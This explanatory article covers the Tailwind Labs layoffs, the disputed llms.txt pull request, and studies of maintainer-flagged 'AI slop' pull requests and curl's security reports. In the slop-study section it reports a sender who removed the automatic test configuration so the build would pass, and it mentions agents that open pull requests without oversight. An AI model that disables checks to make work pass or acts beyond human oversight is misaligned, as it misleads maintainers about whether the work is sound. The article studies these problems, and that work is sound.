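# Open-source maintainers and LLM-generated pull requests after the Tailwind layoffs

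## Pull requests, maintainers and the Tailwind layoffs

Anyone may read, use, change and share open-source software under the terms of its licence. Web browsers, phones and bank systems contain a lot of it. Many projects keep their code in public on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, and accept changes from strangers. In the past few years, these contributors have used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write working code from requests in plain English.

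In January 2026 Tailwind Labs, the small Canadian company behind a very popular tool for styling web pages, laid off three of its four engineers and blamed AI. The public argument that followed also covered a complaint from open-source maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, that language models write more and more of the changes they receive and have to check, often unpaid. The two issues are easy to confuse because news of the layoffs came out in the comments on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how pull requests work.

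### How an outsider changes a project

A project's code sits in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change made to them. Anyone can read a public repository, but only a few people have write access, the right to change it. Suppose a developer without write access uses a free calendar library and finds that it gets leap years wrong.

The developer first copies the repository to a personal account. Changes to this copy, called a fork, don't affect the original. The developer corrects the faulty lines in the fork, perhaps adds a test for 29 February, and saves the work as one or more commits, each with a short note on what changed. The developer then opens a pull request, which asks someone with write access to pull those commits into the original project. The pull request is a public page on the original project that shows the old and new lines side by side (the "diff"),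 the developer's explanation, and a thread where others can comment.

On most sizeable projects, a new pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), in which servers build the software with the change included and run the project's tests on it. This usually takes minutes and catches code that doesn't build or that breaks something the tests cover. CI can't determine whether the project wants the change, whether the design will cause problems in two years, or whether the tests miss an important case. Someone has to read the diff to judge those things, which programmers call review. The reviewer may ask for corrections, and the developer then adds commits to the same pull request, which triggers the tests again. This process can repeat several times, and it can finish in an afternoon or stall for months.

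If the reviewer is satisfied, someone with write access merges the pull request, and the new code reaches users with the next release. Otherwise someone closes it and the code stays as it was. Maintainers don't have to do either, and many pull requests stay open. Merging also makes the maintainers responsible for the fix. If it breaks something else, they have to deal with it, and the developer with the leap-year problem may never come back.

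### Who maintainers are

Maintainers have the right to accept changes to a project and are responsible for keeping it working. They review proposed changes, answer issues (public bug reports and feature requests), fix security holes, publish releases, and adapt the software when something it depends on changes. They don't need a qualification. A maintainer is typically the person who started the project, or someone who contributed for long enough that the existing maintainers gave them the right to accept changes.

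Some maintainers draw a salary from a company built around the project or from a large firm that relies on it. Many work unpaid in the evenings. Jeffrey Paul, who heads open-source work at the agency Fueled, pointed out in LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026) that many critical parts of the web have no major company attached and no significant funding. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry group OpenUK, added that open-source use had grown enormously over a decade without bringing maintainers better support. LeadDev also cited a 2024 Harvard Business School estimate that puts the economic value of open-source software at $8.8 trillion. That figure reflects what firms would have to spend if the free code did not exist, not what people earn by writing it.

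### What Tailwind Labs sold

By these standards Tailwind was well off, since it had a company with paid staff behind it. Its founder, Adam Wathan, started the project for his own use. CSS is the language that controls how a web page looks, and Tailwind CSS gives developers many small ready-made styles to type straight into the page, such as `text-center`, which centres text. In a 2025 survey of CSS users, 51% of respondents used Tailwind, according to Scott (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. The AI tools Lovable, Bolt and v0, which build websites from a written description, also routinely produce Tailwind code, according to the trade-news site PPC Land.

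All of that use was free under Tailwind CSS's MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. The company made its money from products built on the framework, chiefly Tailwind Plus (earlier Tailwind UI), a library of professionally designed page templates and components. Customers paid once, $299 for an individual or $979 for a team of up to 25, and got the library and all future additions to it (Gooding, 2026, *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*). This worked very well for a while. PPC Land put sales of Tailwind UI at more than $2 million by 2020, and at its largest the company had eight people.

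Wathan has described Tailwind's documentation as the only way people learned that its paid products existed. Developers who had forgotten the name of a style would search for it, land on the reference pages, and notice that the company also sold finished components, which some of them bought. Because each customer paid only once, the company constantly needed new ones.

### Traffic down 40%, revenue down 80%

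Tailwind's revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023 and was down close to 80% by January 2026. Traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023, although more people than ever were using the framework. Wathan gave these figures in the GitHub comment that announced the layoffs, and Willison (2026) reproduced the comment on his blog.

In Tighten's podcast interview *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan blamed AI for two separate losses. Developers who once used the documentation now ask an AI assistant, so fewer of them see the paid products. Developers who do know about the products have less reason to buy them, since the assistant can produce a passable menu or sign-up form.

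Lost visits seem to have been the smaller part of the trouble. Fewer visits alone should have cut revenue by roughly 40%, but it fell by 80%. Each visit was therefore bringing in roughly a third of what it used to, assuming both percentages run from the same starting point. AI-made components are an obvious possible reason why people who did reach the site bought less, but Wathan named several others in Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*. By 2023 almost every web developer had heard of Tailwind, which is a problem for a business that depends on first-time buyers. Competitors had also appeared, some of them free, including shadcn/ui, a component library built on Tailwind itself.

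Wathan said in that interview that AI was a big part of the story but not necessarily all of it, a much milder claim than the "brutal impact" of the January comment. Tom Wilkie, chief technology officer of the software company Grafana Labs, told LeadDev that AI was an excuse for not having built a successful business. That seems too strong, since Tailwind had paid eight people well for years. But the timing is weaker evidence of AI's role than it appears. ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, just before the decline began, but by Wathan's account the market was also filling up then. Nobody outside the company has the sales data needed to separate the two effects.

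Revenue fell only slightly each month and the company could still pay its bills, so Wathan didn't recognize how serious the decline was and kept assuming that sales had leveled off. Over the Christmas holidays of 2025, he finally plotted the trend. Revenue was dropping by around $15,000 a month, and in about six months the company would be unable to meet its payroll. Tailwind Labs had no investor money to fall back on, and Wathan decided to cut staff while the company could still afford decent severance pay.

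### Pull request #2388

Meanwhile, a pull request had been waiting since 18 November 2025, when, by Gooding's account, a developer who goes by quantizor proposed adding an `llms.txt` file to the repository for Tailwind's website. Such a file is a plain-text version of a site's content meant for language models. According to 0xkniraj's *Tailwind CSS Lays Off 75% of Engineering Team*, which gives the fullest account of what followed, the change would have joined all 185 documentation files into one long text, without the web formatting, so that an AI assistant could take in the whole manual at once.

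Wathan left the pull request alone for about seven weeks, though he later remembered it as six months. He could see that users would like it, but also that it would give them one more reason never to visit the site. When people in the thread asked why nobody had merged it, he closed it, explaining that he had no time for work that did not help pay the bills. Quantizor objected that this was unfriendly to open source and that the file would hardly affect visits from likely buyers. Another commenter complained that the company was putting money ahead of helping its users. Wathan replied that three quarters of the engineering team had lost their jobs the day before. Neowin's *Tailwind lays off 75% employees as AI kills majority of its revenue* quoted his warning that the framework itself would become "unmaintained abandonware" unless he could fix the business.

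quantizor had a fair point about the file itself. AI companies' crawlers had been reading Tailwind's public documentation for years without a special version, and 0xkniraj quoted John Mueller, a Google search analyst, as saying in June 2025 that no AI system was using `llms.txt`. Closing the pull request probably saved the company very few visits. Wathan's other reason, that he had no time to spare for it, does not depend on that number.

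The argument in the thread escalated. Some commenters had discovered that paying sponsors received a file of instructions for AI assistants, and accused the company of charging for what it refused to provide for free. Wathan replied that the file contained his personal opinions on good style and none of the documentation. At one point he made the repository private, which he later attributed to overreacting under financial strain, and he eventually locked the discussion.

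Accounts of the affair differ on two details, one of which is the date of the layoffs. Wathan's comment said they had happened "yesterday". 0xkniraj dates the comment to 6 January, which would put the layoffs on the 5th, while PPC Land dates the comment to the 7th and the layoffs to the 6th. Time zones may explain the difference.

The 75% figure refers to engineers. Tailwind Labs had four and kept one. Neowin's headline reported this as 75% of employees, and Wathan himself wrote loosely of "75% of the team" elsewhere in the thread. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, the three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee stayed. Three of eight people therefore lost their jobs, a little under 40% of the company. Wathan chose the percentage on purpose because he felt that "3 people" understated what had happened to a team that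 size.

Tailwind Labs laid off its engineers because sales had collapsed, not because of a flood of pull requests. The only pull request involved came from a single developer, and nobody reviewed it. Wathan objected to its effect on the business and the time it would take, not to machine-written code, and he told Tighten that AI was the most transformative thing he had used in his programming career.

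### From sponsors to Shopify

The publicity turned the business around after two years of other attempts had failed. Within days, companies including Gumroad, Vercel and Google began to announce sponsorships, and some of the new sponsors had ignored Wathan's earlier approaches. Tailwind Labs was already receiving about $1 million a year from corporate sponsors, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. When Wathan spoke to Startups for the Rest of Us some time later, sponsorship alone was covering all the expenses of the company, which was by then much smaller.

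Wathan was grateful for the sponsorships but did not trust them to last. He told Tighten that a sponsorship is the first thing a company cuts in a bad year, and he suspected that some sponsors had come for the good press. He kept looking for something to sell and started work on ui.sh, which he planned to offer by paid subscription.

That plan ended on 9 September 2026, when Wathan (2026) announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, was taking over the business. Scott reported that the terms were undisclosed. The framework keeps its MIT licence, and Wathan's team continues to maintain it with Shopify's support, but Tailwind Plus and ui.sh are closed to new customers.

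## The complaint maintainers made in January 2026

The clearest statement of the maintainers' complaint is a short blog post by an unnamed maintainer, *Will AI cannibalize open-source?* It is undated, but it quotes Wathan's comment about the layoffs, so it was written in early January 2026 at the earliest, and possibly some weeks later. The author starts with the daily work of dealing with more and more LLM-generated pull requests, "piling up in an endless queue of PRs to review", which tend to be long and dense, with one line of explanation. The author then discusses the future of open source as a whole, with the Tailwind layoffs as the "canary in the coal mine".

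### The argument

The post takes about three minutes to read, and its author leaves several steps for the reader to fill in. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. LLM-generated pull requests are multiplying.
2. Each one costs the reviewer more than it cost the sender.
3. The reviewer is unpaid.
4. Open source rests on reciprocity, voluntary contribution and attribution.
5. AI weakens all three.

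The author concludes that open source will survive, but with fewer hobbyist maintainers and more corporate control.

The author compares the sender's effort with the reviewer's only indirectly, through the complaint about long changes with a one-line comment. The sender has put little work into explaining the code, and the reviewer still has to read all of it. On pay, the author says only that maintaining unpaid projects was already a heavy burden before AI.

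Reciprocity is the norm that people who benefit from shared software give something back. The author thinks AI companies broke a social contract by training their models on public code, even though they violated no licence. The post compares them to the United Fruit Company, an American firm that grew bananas across Central America and became a symbol of taking wealth out of a region.

Attribution means naming whoever wrote the code. Programmers value it because being known helps them find work and gives sponsors a reason to pay them. When a model writes Tailwind-style code without mentioning Tailwind, the person who asked for it benefits but never learns whom to credit.

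The post covers voluntary contribution in the least detail. The author is probably thinking of the pull request queue, where people who volunteered to write software now spend their evenings checking code generated by somebody else's model.

The conclusion follows if hobbyists maintain projects in return for recognition, some help from other users and occasionally a job. If their unpaid hours go up while those rewards shrink, some of them will stop. Salaried maintainers depend much less on those rewards, so a larger share of the remaining work would fall to them and their employers. The author therefore expects large, company-backed projects such as Kubernetes, Linux, Postgres and Grafana to become even more important. The projects most at risk are small unpaid ones and those that mainly supply routine code, documentation or conventions, which a model can produce on request. The author would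 rather own an open-source company that sells hosting or data than one that depends on people reading its documentation.

The post allows that AI could let anyone with an idea build it and take over dull upkeep such as updating dependencies and patching known security holes. But the author thinks the noise has to be dealt with first, and cites Daniel Stenberg, creator of the data-transfer tool curl. Stenberg has likened the AI-generated bug reports his project receives to an attack that floods a server with traffic, though bug reports arrive separately from pull requests.

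### What the author expected to happen

The post predicted, among other things, that projects would require contributors to disclose AI-generated code and would adopt stricter pull request templates (the forms contributors fill in when opening a pull request). It also predicted that some projects would ban LLM-generated pull requests altogether.

The author also expected AI models to write the code, sort incoming issues and review pull requests, while a human maintainer made the final decision. The author did not look forward to this, and borrowed the writer Cory Doctorow's phrase "accountability sink" for a person whose real function is to take the blame when the machine gets something wrong.

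Other predictions are that more companies would stop publishing their code, so that nobody could train a model on it and erode their advantage. Those that kept publishing would switch to licences with "no-training" clauses, or to restrictive ones like the SSPL, which requires anyone who sells the software as an online service to publish the code that runs the service.

The prediction about bans was not bold, since the drawing tool project tldraw announced on 15 January that it would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. The prediction about closed code soon had an example in Cal.com, a scheduling software company that went closed source after five years of championing open source, as ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* reported. But in April its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gave a different reason from the one in the post, writing that AI had made attacks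 on software more dangerous and that the company had customer data to protect.

### How many others complained about queues

The layoffs led to a much longer discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where kevlened's thread *Creators of Tailwind laid off 75% of their engineering team* had 802 comments after about a day. Most of the comments were about money. People argued over whether a one-off payment for lifetime access could ever have supported a company, how much business Tailwind had lost to free competitors, and whether AI-made components were any good.

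Hardly anyone mentioned a queue of machine-written pull requests. Nearly all discussion of pull requests was about #2388, the `llms.txt` proposal. One commenter thought maintainers were entitled to refuse a change that they would have to support and nobody had shown to be useful. Others noticed that #2388 relied on a library by quantizor, who had proposed the change, and suspected that adding the library was the real purpose. Quantizor replied that an earlier version without the library had kept breaking, and that the only gain was one more download. These objections come up with any code from a stranger, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Another commenter expected the Tailwind framework to be fine because its community sent so many pull requests.

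This is weak evidence about the queues, because the thread was about a company losing its income and attracted that company's customers. But it does suggest that the link between Tailwind and maintainers' workload was far from obvious at the time.

The maintainer grokys, whose project has tens of thousands of users, probably came closest to making the labour complaint. People start because it's fun, grokys wrote, but a popular project becomes "like an unpaid job with really demanding customers". In that comment, grokys didn't blame AI for the demands.

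The rest of the post's argument would have been familiar to the thread's readers. The user port11 complained that businesses take everything they can from open source and return nothing, and that LLMs are speeding this up. The user nz had seen programmers copy distinctive code between projects without credit well before LLMs, and thought LLMs made such copying undetectable and easy to do on a large scale. The user tazjin advised anyone starting a project to choose the AGPL, which requires companies to share their changes even if they only run the software as an online service, and to sell exceptions to companies that don't want to share theirs. The user matt-p wondered whether to take code off GitHub and offer it as a zip file on a website, where it was less likely to end up in a training set.

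TeMPOraL rejected the premise of these complaints, arguing that if you publish code to help people, a model that learns from it makes it more helpful, and only those who wanted money or a reputation have lost anything. Another user, jcattle, replied that training can make the code more helpful and still harm the project by cutting its funding. TeMPOraL's argument has some force against the worry about attribution, but it doesn't address the complaint about review, because even maintainers who want neither money nor fame have limited free time.

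### The newsletter that joined the two

In the second half of January, the newsletter Open Source Ready connected the Tailwind layoffs to tldraw's decision to turn away outside contributors. Its issue *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests* covered both, along with a third story that suggests a different conclusion.

The AI company Anthropic had recently bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was using Anthropic's model Claude to work through the project's backlog of issues, and he predicted that LLMs would almost entirely maintain some open-source projects by the end of the year. In his view, a GitHub issue is already a prompt, meaning that a maintainer can give the bug report to a model and get back a fix.

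If Sumner is right, outside pull requests lose much of their purpose, because the maintainer can produce the same code without waiting for a stranger. Glauber Costa, who runs the database company Turso, agreed in part. Costa thought models were well suited to work that is easy to verify, such as fixing a bug, where somebody has already decided what the software should do. Costa would leave people to decide which features to add and how other programs should interact with the software, because those decisions take taste. Even the easier work needs review. In one experiment, Costa's team opened almost 30 issues about its own code, then closed some when human reviewers found that the checks were there for a good reason.

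John McBride called Sumner "wildly out of touch" on the newsletter's podcast. McBride thought the hard part of running a project was managing what contributors and users expect of it, and knew of no AI system that could take that over.

The newsletter's author concluded that several of the arrangements behind open source were breaking at once. One was the use of free documentation to lead people to paid products, which had failed Tailwind. Another was volunteer code contributions, which tldraw had stopped accepting. The author also listed the assumption that maintainers' time is the main scarce resource, which is odd, because tldraw stopped accepting code for lack of time to review it. Bun's experience suggests that writing fixes may no longer be the bottleneck, but that doesn't mean judging them has become any quicker.

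Amanda Brock of OpenUK made a similar connection in an interview for LeadDev's 3 February article. She said maintainers faced new pressure from AI companies scraping their projects for data and from slop, their word for unsolicited, low-value AI output. She saw a growing risk of burnout as a result. She was more cautious about Tailwind, suggesting that its business may not have been good enough, or that it may have been unlucky in its timing and too small to absorb a change that bigger companies had the staff and procedures to handle. Her second explanation is consistent with the unnamed maintainer's forecast that large, well-funded projects will fare best.

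### One problem or two?

An obvious objection to using Tailwind as a warning about pull requests is that Tailwind Labs suffered because people stopped visiting its website, whereas maintainers with long queues have too many people coming to their repositories. A company can lose its customers to AI without receiving any machine-written pull requests, and a volunteer project can be overwhelmed by them even if it has nothing to sell.

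Some comments in the Hacker News thread support treating the two separately. The user burningChrome, who does search marketing on the side for four companies, reported that all four had lost up to 40% of their traffic since people began asking LLMs instead of searching. Another commenter had made a living from programming courses for ten years and now earned almost nothing from them. Far fewer people visited this commenter's blog, though those who did were as likely to buy as before. Neither account involves pull requests. *Tailwind monetization*, by an open-source developer, argues more broadly that the trend hurts any product that sells information and relies on search engines to bring in buyers. The same developer thought it was a bit of a stretch to treat three people losing their jobs as a signal about the whole industry.

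The remedies differ too. Sponsors rescued Tailwind with funding, though *Can Open Source Survive AI?* raised the question of what happens to less widely used projects. Sponsorship shortens a project's pull request queue only if the project spends the money on reviewers. Refusing outside code, as tldraw did, saves maintainers time but doesn't bring in customers.

Those who see a single problem reply that in both cases AI separates using a project from supporting it. The economists Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) make this argument with a model of "vibe coding", in which an AI agent builds software by choosing and assembling open-source parts for a user who often never reads the documentation, reports a bug or otherwise deals with the maintainers. Developers in the model decide whether to start an open-source project, so anything that changes what they get back from users can change how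 much open-source software there is. This is close to the unnamed maintainer's worry about incentives.

The trade site DevOps.com put the complaint more bluntly in *Will AI kill the OSS star*: "Usage goes up, but engagement goes down." The article cites falling documentation traffic and a shortage of thoughtful contributions as signs of this. *Open Source Is Getting Used to Death*, on Julien Danjou's blog, responds to the objection that AI agents contribute too. It grants that agents help with mechanical work by opening pull requests and sorting issues, but argues that they don't replace a person who cared enough to read the code and tell its author that it mattered. The post also acknowledges that part of its argument is a bet on where things are heading.

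For lost revenue the reply works well. Tailwind had more users than ever and fewer readers, and the readers were the ones who paid.

The argument that AI separates use from support fits pull requests less well, because someone who sends one is at least trying to support the project. Here AI has separated contributing from the understanding that used to come with it. Before LLMs, a stranger who wanted to fix the leap-year bug in a calendar library had to learn how the library handled dates. That effort discouraged idle offers and occasionally produced a new maintainer. An LLM lets the stranger skip that step, much as it lets a Tailwind user skip the manual. But the resemblance is loose, and the predictions differ. If engagement simply fell, maintainers' queues would shrink. The queue becomes endless only if careless contributions grow faster than careful ones disappear, which may well be happening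 but can't be shown from Tailwind's sales figures.

Both problems limit the time a maintainer has for review, and Wathan's lack of time for #2388 was one example. A project that loses income has fewer paid hours for review, which makes a growing queue harder to handle. This applies only to projects that had income. The unpaid hobbyists who are the post's main concern had no revenue to lose, so for them the argument rests on the review queue alone.

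## What counts as an LLM-generated pull request

The unnamed maintainer complained of an endless queue of LLM-generated pull requests without defining the term. It covers both a fix that a developer gets from a model, checks line by line and can answer questions about, and one that someone gets by pasting a bug report into a chatbot and submits unread. Many maintainers welcome the first kind and resent the second, so a count that combines them is a poor measure of the burden on reviewers.

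### Four terms

- An LLM-generated pull request is one whose code a large language model mostly wrote, whether or not a person checked it.
- An AI-assisted pull request comes from a person who had help from AI but understands the change and answers for it.
- An agent-submitted pull request is one that software both wrote and opened, with little or no human oversight.
- AI slop is maintainers' term for low-value AI output that nobody asked for.

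The terms overlap. If a model writes a whole patch and a person then studies and tests it, the pull request is both LLM-generated and AI-assisted. An agent-submitted pull request can't be AI-assisted, because nobody takes responsibility for it, but it may still contain a useful fix, since "slop" is the only one of these terms that is a judgement of quality.

Most projects with written rules on AI accept AI-assisted pull requests but refuse ones that nobody has checked. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, read 281 such policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. They found that 83.3% allow or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% also require a high level of human involvement, for instance that contributors understand, review and test what they send. The researchers found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000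 repositories.

Some projects accept AI-written code but not pull requests from autonomous agents. The maintainers of Rust Analyzer, a programming tool, allow AI but want a person who understands the work to be involved, and they don't let autonomous agents open pull requests. In their guidelines, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell any agent operating without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets.

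The line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work is harder to agree on. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to describe their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but its maintainers admit that the boundary is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone over it. At PicoClaw, an AI assistant, "fully AI-generated" means that AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it, which could well count as AI-assisted under the definitions above. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) avoids the boundary by using the broader term "AI-mediated contribution", which covers anything that AI materially shaped, including the explanation or the review. The term is useful for studying policies but too broad for the complaint about queues, because it can include a carefully handwritten patch with an AI-written description.

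Maintainers also use "slop" in different ways. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the rules of pi-mono, which allow contributors to write code with AI but not to submit "AI-generated slop without understanding it". It also quotes the developer of the game Mindustry, who promises to reject and block anyone sending a lot of code that is "obviously written by AI", and calls it slop. The Mindustry developer objects to code that looks machine-written, whether or not the contributor understands it. The maintainers of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, list symptoms such as long, unreviewed prose, padded commit messages and tests that don't exercise the change.

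### Four hard cases

Suppose someone who doesn't know how a calendar library works asks a model to fix its handling of leap years, and the patch happens to be correct. The pull request is LLM-generated rather than AI-assisted, because the sender can't explain it. Calling a working fix slop seems unfair, but many projects would refuse it anyway. Only nine of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues read explicitly accept less than a high level of human involvement. One is Gemini Voyager's, which doesn't require contributors to understand every line their agent wrote.

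The stricter rule makes sense from the reviewer's side. Someone has to check that the patch is correct, and a sender who can't do so leaves all the checking to the maintainer. If the reviewer asks why the code treats 2100 differently from 2096, the sender can only pass the question on to the model.

If the sender understands the patch but doesn't mention that a model wrote most of it, the pull request counts as AI-assisted. The omission doesn't make the code any worse, but it may break a project's rules. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, reject pull requests they suspect of undisclosed AI use, while Python's maintainers appreciate disclosure but don't require it.

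Such rules are hard to enforce. Saffron, who works on the forum software Discourse, points out in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that a proper pull request made with AI help can be indistinguishable from one made without it. Saffron would rather ask whether the sender vouches for the code, and treats code as ready for review if they do and as a prototype if they don't, which people should share as a demonstration instead of a pull request. Asking people about AI doesn't work well either. The curl project required people reporting security problems to declare any AI use on a form, but LWN, a Linux news site, reported that they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Counting AI-assisted pull requests by disclosures will therefore miss many, probably the good ones above all, since reviewers have little reason to ask about those.

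A beginner can get into trouble without using AI at all. A student might write a leap-year fix by hand, put it in the wrong file, forget the tests and explain it at great length. None of the four terms applies, but the reviewer sees much the same faults as in careless AI output and may well call it slop. That mistake hardly affects the reviewer's workload, but it could get the student banned. Bans are the second most common countermeasure against slop in the policies that Hora and colleagues studied. The maintainers of the testing tool Vitest are gentler. They label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. A response only shows that somebody is there, but a beginner can easily give one.

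The remaining case is a patch that correctly solves a problem nobody has. A model scans the calendar library and opens an issue about wrong dates produced by a combination of settings that no program uses. Someone else's model writes a patch that fixes the issue and passes all the tests. The patch is still close to worthless, even if the sender understands it and discloses the AI use.

A link to an issue used to be decent evidence that somebody wanted the change, but it is weaker if software can write issues too, as tldraw found with its own AI-written issues. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, want contributors to get approval in an issue before starting any significant change. That helps if a maintainer has thought about the issue before approving it.

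### What maintainers have labelled as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted a pull request as slop if a maintainer had called it that. They searched 10,000 popular, actively maintained GitHub repositories for pull requests with a label to that effect or with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title, since maintainers often rename the ones they reject. One of the researchers checked the 1,959 matches and removed 173 false ones, for instance where "slop" meant something else, leaving 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

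The earliest dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were never more than a handful a month. The number rose to 50 in October 2025 and 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and was 335 in July, the last month in the data. Some of this growth may have come from the phrase "AI slop" becoming popular during the same period, as Raskin and colleagues acknowledge. The counts also don't measure how fast pull requests of all kinds have grown.

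Half of the 76 repositories had fewer than five slop pull requests, while two repositories accounted for about 42% of the total. Transformers, a library of models from the AI company Hugging Face, had 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, had 291. The slop pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. Most of these had sent only one, though one account had sent 52.

The total is a lower bound, because the search could not find bad pull requests that maintainers closed without renaming or labelling them, and maintainers of the 9,924 repositories with no matches may use other words. The search may also have counted some good pull requests, since one of its label terms was `ai-pr`, which on its face describes a pull request's origin rather than its quality.

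Flagged pull requests were typically small, with medians of 33 lines added, two lines deleted and two files changed. That doesn't match the unnamed maintainer's description of long, dense changes, although one in twenty added more than 1,258 lines. Raskin and colleagues compared their sample with 166,884 pull requests that Georgios Gousios and colleagues had studied in 2014, long before AI coding tools. The median there was also two files, so size alone is a poor way to recognize slop.

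Of the flagged pull requests, 97.9% were closed without a merge. Maintainers closed about 90% of these, and bots or the senders closed the rest. Maintainers merged only 11, whereas nearly 85% of pull requests in the 2014 sample were merged. Because maintainers mostly use the slop label for pull requests they have decided to reject, this comparison doesn't show how often they accept LLM-generated pull requests in general. The median time to closure was about six hours, which measures how long a pull request stayed open, not how long anybody worked on it.

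Only 13.9% of the senders disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the others may not have used AI. Raskin and colleagues accept that maintainers may have mistaken inexperienced people's poor work for AI output, but they are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of senders protested. This is weak evidence, because beginners whose first contribution is called "slop" may leave without objecting.

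### The reasons they gave

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. They ordered the reasons roughly from most concrete to most subjective, and a pull request could have more than one. The counts here include only maintainers' reasons. Another 160 reasons came from bots, and most of these were that the sender hadn't followed the contribution guidelines or that the pull request looked AI-generated.

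| Type of reason | What maintainers objected to, and how often |
|---|---|
| Failed a basic check | Too little evidence of testing (67), failed build (42), an AI signature left in the work (7) |
| Bad code | Fix doesn't work (64), possibly malicious (3) |
| Already done | Duplicate of an open pull request (76), problem already fixed (18), replaced by a newer pull request (12) |
| Ignored the project's needs | Pointless change (92), imaginary fault or undiscussed feature (46), issue assigned to someone else (15), trivial change (5) |
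| Unreasonable change | Makes no sense (122), inconsistent (49), too large or too small (37), poor quality (36) |
| Broke the rules | AI policy (141), contribution guidelines (88), misuse of the repository (13) |
| The sender | Suspicious profile (82), no reply (20) |
| Personal judgement | "Looks AI to me" (117), opposition to AI on principle (9) |
| No reason given | 439 |

A script could detect some of these problems, such as a failed build or a missing test, but others require someone who knows the project. One sender removed the configuration for the automatic tests so that the build would pass. Others fixed faults that could never occur in practice, or "corrected" code that worked as intended. These resemble the patch for the invented calendar issue. Two thirds of all the flagged pull requests were linked to an issue.

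The "slop" category includes 12 pull requests that were replaced by newer ones. This is odd, because maintainers had found part of each change useful enough to include in another pull request.

Nearly 60% of the reasons maintainers gave concern the change itself and whether the project needed it, which supports treating slop as a judgement of quality. But in 133 cases maintainers objected only that AI had been involved, or seemed to have been. Most of these were "looks AI to me" cases, in which the maintainer pointed to no fault in the code. Both the careful developer who used AI and the long-winded student risk this kind of objection. In the AI policy cases, some senders had used AI where the project bans it, and others had merely failed to mention it or had let it write the description.

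In the figures from Raskin and colleagues, maintainers closed or flagged 439 pull requests without giving a reason. This is the largest single group, but it is about a quarter of the 1,779 pull requests that were still online when the researchers read them, not the majority they report. The researchers also write that a large majority were closed or flagged for AI policies or the sender's profile, but maintainers gave those reasons only 223 times. All the reasons together, including those from bots, add up to 1,760, so at least 19 pull requests have no entry.

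Most of the unexplained cases come from two projects, Transformers and Click. Without them, the number drops from 439 to 100, or roughly one in ten. Raskin and colleagues suspect that maintainers who have dealt with many such pull requests get tired of explaining themselves. They also say that a project may have a policy of not replying, or that the discussion may have happened in private.

### Security reports at curl

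Much of the publicity about AI slop has come from curl, but its trouble was with security reports, not pull requests. A security report is a claim that existing code has a hole an attacker could use. It often arrives in private, and the team has to investigate until it can confirm the hole or rule it out. From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

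Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* why the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Not all the bad reports were obviously AI-generated. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. He also complained of "human slop", which differed only in that the team couldn't immediately tell that an AI had made it. Curl was unusual, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase in reports.

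Pull requests had not been a problem for curl, according to the same post. Nobody has to look at one until about 200 automatic CI jobs have passed. Those jobs are a good defence against broken code, but they wouldn't stop the duplicates and pointless changes that Raskin and colleagues often found.

Ending the bounty didn't immediately stop the slop. Stenberg wrote in a mailing-list update on 12 February that fewer reports were coming in but some were still AI slop (*Daniel's week*, 2026). The project had moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, but soon regretted the move and returned on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

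Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem by late April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them made with AI, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%. Ending the payments could explain why there was less junk, but not why there were more good reports, which probably came from better AI tools.

In October, Stenberg objected in *ignore the slop* to people who call every AI-written report slop, because the ones he receives are typically accurate, though much too wordy. If "slop" meant anything made with AI, curl would be getting more of it than ever.

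Accurate reports can still be of little use. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the last would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg added that AI tends to find problems no user has run into.

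Slop disappeared from curl's security reports in the spring of 2026, while the number of pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop was approaching its peak. One likely reason is that reporters can demonstrate a vulnerability with a working example, which AI has made easy to include. Contributors can't use a working example to prove that a project wants a new feature or a rewritten function.

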